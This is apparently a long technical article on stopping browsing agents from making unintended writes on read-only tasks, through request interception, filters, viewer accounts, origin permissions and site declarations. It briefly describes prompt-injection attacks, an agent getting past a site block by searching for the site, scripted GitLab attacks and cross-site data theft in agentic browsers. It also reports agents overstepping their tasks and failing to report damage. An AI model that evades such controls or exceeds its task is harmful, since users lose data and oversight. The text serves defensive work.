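Even when a page shows no sign of a save, the browser still has to send a request to the server. A tool that uses request interception can inspect each outgoing request and block the save. This doesn't depend on the agent keeping to its task, which agents don't always do. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were only supposed to retrieve information wrote thousands of pages to a public wiki.

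Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *ceLLMate* that requests are a better place for controls than clicks. Their system restricts what a browsing agent can do, mainly to protect it from web pages whose text tricks agents into harmful actions. A click on the same spot on the screen may open an email or delete it, and rules about particular actions are easy to get around. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it could search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result. By contrast, a POST to GitLab's address for SSH keys adds a key to the user's account, whichever click or script sent it.

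### How a tool holds a request

Chrome has a debugging protocol that lets another program control the browser. According to Chrome DevTools' *Fetch Domain*, the program can ask the browser to pause every request, or only those whose address matches a pattern. The browser reports the details of each paused request and waits for the program to send one of three commands.

| Command | What the browser does | What the page's script receives |
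|---|---|---|
| Continue | Sends the request, with changes if the program makes any | The server's response |
| Fail | Drops the request | A network error |
| Fulfil | Drops the request | A response that the program supplies |

The program can also pause a request after the server has responded. This helps with reading the result, but by then it is too late to prevent a write. Pausing a request before it is sent delays the page, which has to wait for the decision. Applying a fixed rule takes almost no time, but consulting a language model about each of several hundred requests would make most pages too slow to use.

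Playwright offers the same choices in a simpler form. Playwright's *Network* explains that a developer writes a function that aborts, continues or answers requests, and attaches it either to one page or to the whole browser context, an isolated session that can contain several tabs. Attaching it to the context is safer for an agent, because a link may open a new window that a function attached to one page would not cover.

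Redirects can get past such a function. Chrome's protocol reports every step of a redirect as a new request, but Playwright calls the function only for the original address and lets the browser follow the rest. A filter could therefore allow a link to /go/81 without checking the redirect to /approve/81.

Requests can also bypass interception through service workers, which are scripts that a site installs in the browser to handle its pages' requests in the background. Playwright's documentation warns that its routing can miss requests handled by a service worker, and suggests blocking service workers. Playwright's *Service Workers* adds that a function attached to the whole browser context can still intercept the worker's own requests. For a read-only task, blocking the workers is simpler, and most sites should work without them.

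A proxy is a separate program that sits between the browser and the internet. It can monitor requests from service workers, as well as beacons that the browser sends after a page has closed. But most traffic is encrypted, so the browser must trust the proxy's certificate before the proxy can read it. The proxy also can't identify which tab or click caused a request.

Meng and colleagues compare these positions. Controls outside the browser are hard to bypass, but they are coarse and may affect unrelated traffic. Controls built into the browser's code give the strongest guarantee, but someone has to maintain a special version of the browser. Extensions and the debugging protocol are easy to install and expose much of the browser's activity, but another extension could interfere with them. The researchers chose a Chrome extension for their prototype.

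### The rule "GET reads, everything else writes"

The simplest filter checks only the HTTP method of a request. WebOperator applies this check after an action, whereas a blocking tool applies it before the request leaves the browser.

Suppose an agent looks for overdue invoices in a company's web application, and the browser sends 340 GET requests and 60 POST requests. Seven of these 400 requests are real writes, meaning they change something the user or a colleague relies on. Five are POSTs from an autosaving form. The other two are GETs, one that marks a message as read and one that creates an empty invoice.

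| | Real writes | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST, which the rule blocks | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| GET, which the rule allows | 2 | 338 | 340 |
| Total | 7 | 393 | 400 |

Precision, the share of blocked requests that were real writes, is 5/60, or about 8%. Recall, the share of real writes that the rule blocked, is 5/7, or about 71%. The rule blocks eleven harmless requests for every write it catches, and misses two of the seven writes.

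Overall accuracy is misleading here too, since the rule classifies 86% of the requests correctly, while a filter that never blocks anything classifies 98% correctly.

The 55 false alarms consist of 31 analytics messages, 18 GraphQL queries, 4 searches and 2 sign-in requests. The number of false alarms is a poor guide to how much damage they do, because blocking the analytics messages would probably go unnoticed, but the agent can't do its job without the searches.

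Real traffic also contains many harmless POSTs. *ClawBench*, which tests agents on live websites, recorded 177,687 POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests in 1,224 runs, or about 145 per run, not counting the final requests that would have completed the tasks.

| Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by other companies | 57.1% |
| Bot checks by content delivery networks, and GraphQL reads | 41.5% |
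| Signing in | 0.7% |
| Shopping carts and session state | 0.2% |
| Form validation | 0.2% |
| Requests with words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

(A content delivery network is a company that delivers a site's pages and often screens out automated visitors.) The researchers inspected the 464 requests in the last row by hand and found none that irreversibly completed a task. The method rule would have raised false alarms for nearly all of this traffic. But the audit has no category for smaller changes, such as autosaved drafts or settings, so it can't show how many of the requests made them.

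### GraphQL and WebSockets

GraphQL is a language in which a page describes the data it wants from the server. A site usually has one address for all GraphQL requests. An operation that reads data is a query, and one that changes data is a mutation. According to GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP*, servers must accept both by POST and may also accept queries by GET. A read and a write can therefore have the same method and the same address, as in this invented example:

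```
POST /graphql
{"operationName": "Departments",
 "query": "query Departments { departments { name } }"}

POST /graphql
{"operationName": "MoveEmployee",
 "query": "mutation MoveEmployee { move(id: 4127, to: 6) { ok } }"}
```

A filter can tell GraphQL queries from mutations by reading the request body. According to the draft specification for GraphQL over HTTP, the name of the "query" field is misleading, because its text may contain several operations, including mutations. When there are several, "operationName" selects the one to run. The filter has to parse the text, find that operation and check its type. Blocking every request that contains the word "mutation" would also block queries sent with an unused mutation and searches for articles about genetic mutations.

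Some sites store their operations on the server in advance, and the page sends only an identifier, such as a long hash, instead of the operation's text. The filter then needs a list of what the operation behind each identifier on that site does.

A GET request can also change data. Responder, a Python web framework, used to run mutations that arrived by GET, so loading an image whose address contained a mutation could create a user account. The fix checks the operation's type and rejects mutations sent by GET, returning status code 405 ("method not allowed"). But the operation's type is only a convention, because a site's code can change data while answering a query.

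Write requests are harder to recognise in WebSocket traffic, because the messages have no method and each site chooses its own format. Playwright lets a tool intercept messages between the page and the server and read, change or block them, but the tool still has to interpret each message. Meng and colleagues note that the messages often encode small edits in a private or binary format, and leave the problem to future work.

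A tool can block WebSockets entirely, but a chat or a shared document may then fail to load. It could instead let the server's messages in and drop those from the page. This fails on many sites because the page must first send a message specifying which updates to receive, and may have to send others to keep the connection open. Unless someone has worked out the site's message format, the tool often has to either break the page or leave the connection unfiltered.

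### Words and patterns in requests

A filter can also check the address or body of a request for words that suggest a write. *When POST Becomes GET* (2026) examines what happens when a request changes from one method to the other. To collect POST requests without causing harm, its crawler drops any that match patterns for destructive or session-changing actions, such as signing out, and any that appear to upload a file. It also avoids buttons outside forms if their text matches such a pattern.

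Pattern matching suits a crawler that visits up to ten pages of a site and can skip whatever looks risky. It protects an agent in a signed-in account less well. The request that moves an employee to Finance goes to /employees/4127 and contains the word "department", which also appears in many harmless requests. A pattern for deletion would also match a help page at /help/delete-account.

Patterns work much better when they are written with knowledge of the software. A filter for SAP's applications could check the IsActiveEntity value to tell a draft from a live record, but that check would be useless on other companies' sites.

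### Classifiers from security research

Security researchers have studied the same problem because of cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page exploits a visitor's open session on another site. Sites need to protect the requests that change something, so tools that test for this weakness first have to find those requests.

For *Mitch*, Calzavara, Conti and colleagues (2019) created accounts on 60 popular sites and labelled the requests that their browser sent. They called a request sensitive if it caused a security-relevant change for a signed-in user and the change was visible in the browser. All PUT and DELETE requests were sensitive, so they focused on the 5,828 GETs and POSTs. Of these, 939 were sensitive, including about 30% of the POSTs and 5% of the GETs.

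The classifier uses up to 49 features of a request, including its method, its length, the number of parameters, and whether any of 21 words, such as "add", "delete" and "subscribe", appear in the address path or parameter names. Single words were weak evidence. For example, 61% of requests with "create" in the path were sensitive, compared with 15% of those without it. Length and the number of parameters mattered most, followed by the method.

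The researchers compared the classifier with two older rules on a tenth of the data that they had set aside.

| Classifier | What it flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAP's rule | Every POST | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| CsFire's rule | Every POST, and every GET with parameters | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Mitch's classifier | Requests that resemble sensitive ones in the training data | 0.78 | 0.67 |

These versions of the rules scored best in the comparison, though the originals were slightly more complicated. BEAP's version is almost the same as "GET reads, everything else writes", so its scores are a useful measure of how that rule performs on real sites. Its precision is higher than in the invented session partly because the researchers left out images, scripts and requests to other companies.

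Calzavara and colleagues consider their classifier the best of the three because it balances precision and recall. That makes sense for a security tester, who has to examine every flagged request. For an agent on a read-only task, a missed write is usually worse than a false alarm. The classifier misses a third of the sensitive requests, while CsFire's rule misses only 3%. A developer could make the classifier flag requests on weaker evidence, which would catch more writes but raise more false alarms.

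The classifier's precision would also be lower in ordinary browsing. About 16% of the requests in the data were sensitive, but only 7 of the 400 in the invented session are real writes. With the same error rates, it would catch about 5 of the 7 and wrongly flag about 14 others, so its precision would fall from 78% to about 25%.

The definition of "sensitive" is another problem. Calzavara and colleagues counted a request as sensitive only if it caused a visible change, because they couldn't look inside the sites' servers. This excludes an autosave that leaves no trace on the page, which a filter for hidden writes needs to find.

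In *Deemon*, Pellegrino, Johns and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by watching the server. They ran ten open-source web applications, including shops, forums and accounting programs, on their own machines. Their tool replayed recorded clicks and logged the database commands that each request caused.

Of 1,380 requests, 1,186 changed the application's state. Most of these only updated sessions, logs or caches, and the researchers judged just 164 to be relevant to security. In AbanteCart, an online shop, all 335 requests changed something, but only 8 were relevant to security. A filter that blocked every change to stored data would therefore have stopped the whole shop. Starting from the 164 requests, the tool found 14 previously unknown weaknesses in four of the applications.

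Deemon filters out routine database changes by discarding similar commands that occur more than once in a recording, on the assumption that routine changes repeat. Pellegrino and colleagues checked the discarded commands by hand and found that all of them were routine. But a form that autosaves three times in one recording would send three similar commands, and Deemon would probably discard them along with the access logs. A version for browsing agents would need another test, such as whether the command changes a table that holds business records.

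Deemon also needs a copy of the server and works only with PHP applications that use a MySQL database, which rules out most sites an agent visits. It is more promising for a company that runs its own software, since the analysis took about 13 minutes per application and could produce a list of requests to block.

### Lists for individual sites

A filter that knows the site can do much better than any general rule. One way to build such a list is to learn it from recorded runs:

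1. A person carries out typical tasks in a test account while a tool records the traffic.
2. The tool groups similar requests, replacing record numbers with a wildcard, so that /employees/4127 and /employees/5280 count as the same address.
3. The person labels each group as a read or a write, and checks the stored data where the answer isn't obvious.
4. During an agent's run, the filter looks up each request in the list.

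In ceLLMate, the list is called an agent sitemap, and Meng and colleagues expect site owners to write it. Each entry maps an HTTP method, an address pattern and, if necessary, part of the request body to a named action. On Amazon, for example, a GET request for the cart page is "ViewCart" and a POST request to a checkout address is "PlaceOrder". Policies allow these actions, deny them, or allow them only if a condition is met, such as a total of no more than $50.

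Before a run, a language model reads the user's task and selects the smallest set of policies the task needs, which the user confirms. The model doesn't see any web pages at this point, so their text can't influence the choice. In tests on shopping, travel and software sites, three models chose the right set for at least 94% of the tasks in each category. Some errors gave the agent more permissions than it needed, which could let a hidden write through.

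Meng and colleagues listed 51 GitLab actions by hand. They then scripted 12 attacks, such as deleting projects and adding SSH keys, to imitate an attacker with full control of the agent. The user's task needed permission only to read and write issues, and the system blocked all 12 attacks. It increased page loading times by 7% to 15%, depending on the length of the list, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to choose an action.

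All the attacks were actions that the policy excluded and the list included. A hidden write is more likely to involve an address that the list's author forgot, such as one that stores the state of a filter. Lists also go out of date when a site changes its addresses.

In the invented session, each piece of knowledge about the site improves the rule:

| Rule | Blocked | Real writes among them | Precision | Recall |
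|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything except GET | 60 | 5 | 8% | 71% |
| Also allow analytics and GraphQL queries | 11 | 5 | 45% | 71% |
| Also allow the site's searches and sign-in | 5 | 5 | 100% | 71% |
| Also block the two GET addresses that write | 7 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

Exceptions for harmless POSTs raise precision but not recall, which stays at 71% until the filter can identify the GETs that write. Their method doesn't distinguish them from other GETs, so someone has to find them, probably by causing each write at least once in a test account. The perfect score in the last row also depends on the agent doing only what the recorded runs covered.

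### One blocked request per task

ClawBench shows how well interception works when someone knows in advance exactly what to block. Its 153 tasks cover everyday errands on 144 live sites, such as ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first worked through each task and identified the final request that would commit it. The benchmark stores that request's address pattern, method and required contents. During an agent's run, a Chrome extension and a program connected through the debugging protocol block any request that matches, keep a copy of it as evidence and let all other requests through.

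In the human runs, the tool blocked every annotated final request and raised no false alarms on navigation traffic. However, the patterns came from these same runs, so a good match isn't surprising. Agents are a harder test because they may reach the same goal by a different route.

Eight models attempted all the tasks, and 111 of their 1,224 runs triggered the block. The published success rates imply that 215 runs passed, so at least 104 passed without triggering it. The scoring rules allow this if the agent did all the earlier steps and something else then stopped it at an acceptable end point. But the published figures don't show whether any agent completed a task by sending a request that the pattern missed.

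The interceptor also raised a false alarm on Soko Glam, a skincare shop. It reacted to a request from the checkout page while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still typing a street address. The request was only a preliminary proposal with empty address fields, and the agent never placed the order. Such a proposal may still leave a half-finished checkout on the shop's server, which would be a side effect if the user had only asked about delivery costs.

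ClawBench leaves out tasks whose effects can't be contained by blocking one request, such as workflows with irreversible writes along the way and uncontrolled changes to account settings. This is sensible for a benchmark that runs on other people's sites, but it removes the cases that matter most for hidden writes. On the employee page, each selection in the dropdown saves automatically. A read-only task also has no final request to annotate, because no request is supposed to change anything, so the tool would have to recognise every write that might happen on the way to the answer.

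### What blocking breaks

Signing in usually sends a POST request, so a strict filter stops the agent from signing in. The user can avoid this by signing in before switching the filter on. But some sites renew the session with a background POST, and if the filter blocks that, the agent may face a sign-in page in the middle of a task.

A blocked search is more dangerous because the agent can mistake the failure for a result. If the page shows an empty list when the request fails, the agent may report that the company has no overdue invoices. Until sites adopt the QUERY method, the filter needs an exception for each site's search. Blocking a bot check can also make a site refuse to show any more pages.

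On a page with optimistic updates, the new value may stay on the screen after the filter has blocked the save. The agent could then report the wrong department or try to reverse a change that was never saved.

How the tool blocks the request affects what the page does next.

| What the tool does | What the page probably does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a network error | Shows an error or tries again later | A retry after the filter is off |
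| Returns a refusal, such as status code 403 | Shows an error and may restore the old value | Some pages stop working |
| Returns an invented success | Shows "Saved" | The agent reports a change that didn't happen |
| Leaves the request waiting | Shows a loading symbol | The agent clicks again |

Returning a fake success response to a blocked request can keep the page running, which is useful in software tests. It is a poor choice for an agent that has to report what happened, and the page's script may still fail if the response lacks data it needs. A refusal is usually better because it correctly indicates that the request didn't succeed, and many pages already handle missing permissions. Either way, the tool should report the blocked request directly to the agent, since the page may not show that it was blocked.

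Retries are a particular problem when the filter blocks a request with a network error, because the page's script can't tell the block from a lost connection and may keep the edit to send later. If the agent works in the user's own browser profile, the edit could go out the next time the user opens the site, when the filter is no longer in place. Using a separate profile that the tool deletes after the run avoids this. The filter should also stay on until the browser has closed completely, so that it catches any save triggered by closing.

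### Blocking or allowing by default

Any list will be incomplete, so a filter needs a policy for unlisted requests. It can either let them through (default-allow) or block them (default-deny).

| Situation | Default-allow | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted read | Works | Fails, and the page may break |
| Unlisted write | Changes the data | Changes nothing |
| New site | Works, with little protection | Barely works until someone makes a list |
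| Site changes its addresses | Protection may stop without warning | Something visibly breaks |

ClawBench allows requests by default because it needs live sites to behave normally, and because someone has already identified the one request that matters. ceLLMate mixes allowing by default with blocking by default. It blocks requests to sites unrelated to the task, and grants no permissions if the user's instruction is too vague. But Meng and colleagues say that an incomplete list leaves the user with "the status quo", which seems to mean that an unlisted save goes through as it would without the system.

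For a read-only task, default-deny is the better policy for POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests. If the filter blocks a search, the task fails and someone can add an exception, whereas a save that gets through because it wasn't on a blocklist may restart an approval or send an email, and nobody may notice for weeks. The argument is weaker for sites that the agent visits only once, because nobody will write a list of exceptions for them. On those sites, the filter could start with general exceptions for GraphQL queries and recognisable searches, though the agent would have to give up on some pages. Asking the user about each unlisted request isn't a good alternative, since few people can tell what a POST to /api/v2/sync does.

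Blocking GETs by default isn't practical, because a page may need hundreds of them to load its text, images and scripts. A filter has to allow most GETs and block only those known or suspected to write, such as the ones sent by sign-out or delete links. Some writes will therefore get through on unfamiliar sites.

Even a filter that recognises every write can't always block the write without also blocking a read. Some mail sites load a message with a GET and then send a POST to mark it as read. Blocking the POST lets the agent read the message while it stays unread for the user. Other sites mark the message as read on the server when they return it, so a single GET does both. The filter must then either allow the change or keep the agent from reading the message.

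## Read-only access: accounts, browser permissions and site declarations

A filter can block a write request only if it recognises it as one. The server makes the change itself, so it can reliably refuse any change that the account has no right to make. Many sites don't offer read-only accounts. For those sites, the browser can restrict where the agent may act, or the agent can rely on what the site's owner has declared about the controls, but both options give weaker protection.

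### Viewer accounts and read-only tokens

Many business applications let an administrator give each account a role. An account with a viewer role can open records but not change them. Suppose the manager's agent has its own account with this role and tries the same two selections on the employee page.

```
10:14:02  GET    /employees/4127                               200
10:14:09  PATCH  /employees/4127   {"department": "Finance"}   403
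10:14:16  PATCH  /employees/4127   {"department": "Sales"}     403
```

For each PATCH, the server looks up the session, finds the viewer role and returns 403 without changing the record. Payroll receives no email, and the pay rise keeps its two signatures. The result would be the same if a timer or a closing tab had sent the request.

A viewer account prevents edits only if the server checks the account's role for every operation. Some sites just hide the editing controls from viewers, so an edit request sent without those controls still succeeds. A company can check for this by sending the server an edit to a test record from a viewer account.

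A well-built page would show a viewer only the word "Sales", not the dropdown. But the manager wanted to know which departments the employee could move to, and that list may appear only in the dropdown. The agent would have to find the list elsewhere or report that its account can't see it.

A viewer role usually protects shared records but not the data a site keeps about the viewer. The agent can still save a filter, trigger a read receipt or use up a free article. In Google Docs, someone with view-only access can press a button to request editing rights, which sends the owner an email. Giving the agent a separate account confines some of these effects to that account. If the agent filters the support queue, the site saves the filter for the agent's account, so the manager still sees all 40 tickets (unless the team shares the view). The agent's actions also appear in the audit log under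 its own account instead of the manager's.

A read-only token gives similar protection to programs that don't use the web pages. The program sends the token, a secret string, with each request to the site's programming interface, and the server allows only the operations that the token covers. For example, Google's "gmail.readonly" permission lets a program read messages but not send them, delete them or mark them as read. An agent with this permission can summarise twelve new messages and leave them all unread, even where a request filter couldn't keep them unread. However, the agent has to work without the browser, and the programming interface may not offer everything that the pages show.

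Many sites have neither viewer roles nor read-only tokens. Shops, banks and mail services generally give each account one owner, who may do everything in it. Adding roles means checking rights throughout the site's code. Tokens also need a system for issuing, storing, limiting and revoking them. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) consider such a system too complex to be worthwhile for most websites, especially small ones.

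### Signed-out browsing and copies of the data

If the information is public, the agent can browse signed out, so there is no account whose records it could change. Whether an agent starts signed out depends on how it reaches the web. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi et al., 2025) distinguishes agents that run as an extension in the user's own browser, with all its open sessions, from agents that open a fresh browser on the same computer and agents that run on a remote machine. The last two kinds usually start without the user's cookies, but the user can sign in during a task, and some remote agents keep that sign-in for later tasks.

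WebOperator's rule treats every action as harmless if the user is not signed in, which is too broad. A signed-out visitor can still send a contact form, join a mailing list or edit a wiki that accepts anonymous changes. Tracking scripts can also collect an email address that the agent types into a form.

When a task needs a signed-in account, the user could give the agent access to that account only. A participant suggested this in a discussion at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, according to the minutes, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). For example, the user would confirm at the start that the agent may read and act in Gmail, and the browser would keep it logged out of everything else. This would protect the other accounts, but the agent could still change anything in the mailbox.

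A company that runs its own software can give the agent a copy of the site with a separate database. If the agent selects Finance there, the department changes only in the copy. The company must disconnect the copy from outside services, because a copy that still uses the real mail server will email the payroll team. A simpler option is to export the relevant records to a spreadsheet and have the agent read it. Copies and exports go out of date, so they suit a question about last month's invoices better than one about today's stock. They also create another set of personal data to protect.

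### Permission by origin in Chrome and other browsers

Google has published a design for its Chrome agent that separates reading from acting by origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port at the start of a web address. All pages under https://hr.example normally share one origin.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may only read content from read-only origins, but it may also click and type on read-writable ones. A gating function determines which origins are relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so a malicious page can't directly make it add another origin. Chrome doesn't show the model any frame from an origin in neither set.

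The design suits tasks that use one site to gather information and another to act on it. In Parker's example, an agent collects ingredients on a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site. With the recipe site in the read-only set, the agent couldn't accidentally post a comment there. But the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it didn't separate reading from acting. Google Cloud says Chrome's "auto browse" feature restricts the agent to origins strictly relevant to the immediate task.

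Two other parts of Chrome's design are relevant to hidden writes. When the model makes up a web address, a fixed check allows it only if the address is known and public. Google added this check to prevent leaks of private data, but it might also stop an agent from guessing an address that triggers an action, which was the danger in the Comet experiment. A separate model vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the proposed action, not the page itself. This protects it from malicious text on the page, but it also means the model has even less evidence of autosave than the agent does.

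Other products let the user set similar limits. OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with a logged-out mode for the agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome lets users grant or withdraw access site by site. Some of these limits are weaker than others. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington paper, reports that in tests from January and February 2026, the separation between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to malicious instructions in web pages. The researchers stole data across sites in Atlas's agent mode and found the preconditions for the attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet.

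Even a perfectly enforced limit by origin is too coarse for the employee page. The view page and the edit page have the same origin:

```
https://hr.example/employees/4127
https://hr.example/employees/4127/edit
```

If the browser puts hr.example in the read-only set, the agent can't search for the employee or open the "Job" tab, because it isn't allowed to click or type. Putting hr.example in the read-writable set allows both, but it also lets the agent change the department. Most read-only tasks in business software require some clicking, so the origin will usually end up in the read-writable set.

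An agent can also change data on a read-only origin just by opening a message or an edit page, because Parker's definition restricts what the agent may do on a page but not which requests the page may send.

In the W3C discussion, one participant called the set of permitted sites an "outer envelope" that would remove much of the risk, leaving other defences to handle the actions still allowed inside it. Another objected that any such boundary will allow actions outside the user's goals. The objection is right for hidden writes, because the unwanted change usually happens on the site the user sent the agent to.

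### Permission files for agents

A site's owner knows which controls save data and could publish that information for agents. Site owners have used robots.txt to give search engine crawlers similar instructions since 1994. Marro and colleagues proposed agent-permissions.json, an equivalent for agents, in January 2026. The file goes at /.well-known/agent-permissions.json, and any page can link to a different file that overrides it.

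The file contains resource rules and action guidelines. Resource rules cover particular elements of a page. Each has a verb such as "read_content", "click_element" or "submit_form", a CSS selector for the elements, and a value that allows or forbids the action. Optional modifiers can limit how often an agent may perform the action or require a person's approval. Action guidelines cover behaviour that the owner can't tie to one element, and combine a term such as MUST NOT with a sentence in ordinary language. The file can also point to an API that agents should use instead of the pages.

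The owner of the employee page could write these two rules, which are invented but follow the proposed format:

```
"resource_rules": [
  {"verb": "click_element",
   "selector": "#department",
   "allowed": true,
   "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}}
],
"action_guidelines": [
  {"directive": "MUST NOT",
   "description": "Change a field to find out which values it accepts."}
]
```

The agent's browser tool can enforce the resource rule by checking the file before each action and stopping any action that needs approval. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that helps tools do this. The guideline, however, goes into the model's instructions, and the model might not follow it.

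Autosave makes such rules harder to write. Marro and colleagues describe an accessibility checker that may open dropdowns and activate form fields but may not submit or modify data. On the employee page, selecting an option modifies data, so permission to use the dropdown conflicts with the ban on modifying data. A rule against "submit_form" wouldn't help, because the page never submits a form. Even the rule above doesn't cover a tool that sets the dropdown's value without clicking, as Playwright's select command does. The tool would have to count that as a click, or the format would need another verb.

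The file can't stop an agent that ignores it. Marro and colleagues left out enforcement because many small sites couldn't afford it and enforcement methods will change faster than the format. They acknowledge that the file's effect depends on whether both websites and the software that runs agents adopt it. The format is still a proposal by a group of researchers, not an official web standard.

### Read-only hints on tools

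A site can give the agent named operations instead of controls whose effects are unclear. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, is a common format in which programs offer such operations, called tools, to AI models. A tool can carry four hints about its effects.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True |
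| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | True |

The defaults are cautious, since a client must assume that a tool without hints may destroy data. According to Model Context Protocol, six separate proposals would change the hints, and an interest group is now assessing the proposals together.

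WebMCP brings the same idea to web pages. A page registers tools in JavaScript or by adding attributes to an HTML form, and an agent in the browser can call them. Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, the draft specification, uses readOnlyHint for a tool that "does not modify any state and only reads data". On the employee page, the site could offer this invented tool:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
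  name: "list_departments",
  description: "List the departments this employee could move to.",
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true },
  execute: () => fetchDepartments()
});
```

The agent could answer the manager's question with one call, without using the dropdown. A browser could go further and offer only tools marked as read-only during a read-only task. The group discussed this in May 2026, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The browser could enforce this rule without relying on the model to choose well. But it would also have to stop the agent from clicking on the page, or the agent could still use the dropdown.

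Participants at the same meeting discussed whether a single division between reading and writing is enough. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one, but a calendar invitation to other people is harder to classify. One member suggested a hint for actions that other people would notice. This resembles the distinction between incidental and consequential writes, but a change that nobody else sees can also matter to a user, who may rely on which messages are marked unread, for example.

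By September, Google (2026) was advising developers to set a "consequentialHint" on tools for significant or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. A tool that saves a filter would probably carry neither this hint nor readOnlyHint, because it changes stored data but few developers would call it consequential. In separate guidance for agent developers, Google (2026) recommends assuming that a tool changes data unless its description or readOnlyHint clearly indicates otherwise.

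WebMCP is still an experiment. Google (2026) offers it from Chrome 149 as an origin trial, a temporary programme in which registered sites can test a feature with real visitors. Microsoft's *WebMCP* listed an Edge trial due to expire on 17 November 2026. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that in June the community group began a broad review of the draft and was moving the work to a W3C working group, which can produce official standards. But Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* reports that at least one browser maker opposes the feature and that it is very unlikely to reach all major browsers in its current form.

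Few sites use it so far, so agents can't yet depend on these hints. Lumar's *WebMCP* cites a July 2026 survey that found almost no deployment outside demonstrations, though Expedia, Booking.com and Shopify had announced plans.

### QUERY as a declaration of a safe request

The QUERY method puts a similar declaration into the request itself. Searches sent by QUERY instead of POST are marked as read-only for every filter between the page and the server. In the invented invoice session, 22 of the 60 blocked POSTs were searches and GraphQL queries. If the site sent those by QUERY, the simplest filter would block 38 requests instead of 60, and the searches would work without a list of exceptions. The filter would still let through the two GETs that write.

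A badly written server could still change data in response to a QUERY, but its developers would have a practical reason to fix this. Reschke and colleagues point out that software can automatically repeat a QUERY after a lost connection, so a server that created a record for each request would soon have duplicates. Developers have no comparable reason to keep searches sent by POST free of side effects.

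Adoption of QUERY has only begun. Wright (2026) reported at the end of June that scripts can already send QUERY requests with the fetch function, but HTML forms can't, and neither Chrome nor Firefox caches the responses. Browsers correct the capitalisation of GET and POST but not of QUERY, so if a developer writes "query" in lower case, a filter that recognises only "QUERY" will block the search. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) reports that support is spreading through programming tools, but predicts that real adoption will take years, as it did for PATCH.

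### Whether to trust a declaration

Any of these declarations can be wrong. A developer may mark a search tool as read-only and later add code that saves each search. A selector such as "#department" stops working when someone renames the element. A malicious site can also lie, and a participant in the W3C discussion noted that a browser can't tell its hints from an honest site's.

Another participant replied that this matters less for hints that steer agents away from something, because those hints help defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs to find only one sensitive control and can do that without hints, while a defender has to protect them all. The critic answered that a shop could abuse even these warnings, for example by marking the normal price as unsafe and steering agents to a "safe" button with a higher price.

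Hidden writes are mostly a problem on honest sites, though. The owner of the employee page gains nothing when an agent restarts an approval, and has to deal with confused approvers. Marro and colleagues argue that agent developers benefit too, because sites have less reason to block an agent that follows their rules. They expect this to work best for shops, booking services and public records, whose value lies in information and services. Sites that depend on advertising have less reason to welcome agents.

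During a read-only task, an agent should therefore usually follow a site's prohibitions but treat its claims of safety only as evidence. If the agent wrongly believes a warning that a dropdown saves immediately, it may miss some information, but if it wrongly believes that a tool is read-only, it may change a record. Similarly, agent-browser, a browser made for AI agents, doesn't let a page's readOnlyHint override the browser's own controls.

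### What site developers can do

Developers can prevent many accidental edits without a new standard. The most useful change is an explicit edit mode. The page shows each record as plain text until the user presses "Edit", and saves changes only after the user presses "Save". An agent that only reads the record then has no active control to change by accident. The plain-text view should also include information that people now get by opening controls, such as the list of possible departments. Otherwise, agents will enter edit mode to find it.

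Where losing work is a real risk, the page can save to a private draft. It should lock the record when someone first edits it, not when they open the form, and a "New" button should create nothing until the user enters something. For a dropdown that triggers emails or approvals, a separate "Apply" button adds one click for the user and makes it clear to an agent that clicking it will change something.

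Some pages will continue to save changes immediately because their users like it. These pages should display a notice of this next to the control, before the first edit. If the developer links the notice to the control with the standard "aria-describedby" attribute, browsers include it in the accessibility tree, where agents and screen reader users can find it. An agent could then distinguish two "Department" dropdowns that otherwise look identical.

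A larger site could also put its editing pages on a separate origin, such as edit.hr.example, and have the server refuse changes sent from anywhere else. A browser that grants permission by origin could then let the agent click freely on the reading pages without letting it act on the editing ones. Splitting an existing application this way would take considerable work. A viewer role takes work too, but it protects the records in any browser and helps human users who only need to look something up.

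## Checking what changed and undoing it

Filters can miss writes, and many sites don't offer viewer accounts, so a user may need to find out after a run what the agent changed. The agent's report is weak evidence of this. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave six small open models database tasks that contained hidden hazards. In at least a fifth of the damaging runs, the user got no usable report of the damage, usually because the agent reached its turn limit before writing one. Those agents had issued the damaging commands themselves, while an agent that causes a hidden write has even less to report because it saw no sign of the write.

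### State comparison

A state comparison records the relevant data before a run and again afterwards, then lists the differences. The task may have permitted some of these changes, and colleagues or the site's scheduled jobs may have made others. The rest are the agent's side effects:

U = D \ (P ∪ X)

The set of unrequested changes is U = D \ (P ∪ X), where D is the set of all differences, P contains the changes that the task permitted, and X contains those made by other people or systems. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and \ removes one set from another. In a read-only task, P is empty except for incidental changes such as a new line in the access log.

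Suppose a colleague updates an employee's phone number while the agent is reading the employee's page. D and X both contain the new phone number, so U is empty. If the agent had moved the employee to Finance, the new department would remain in U.

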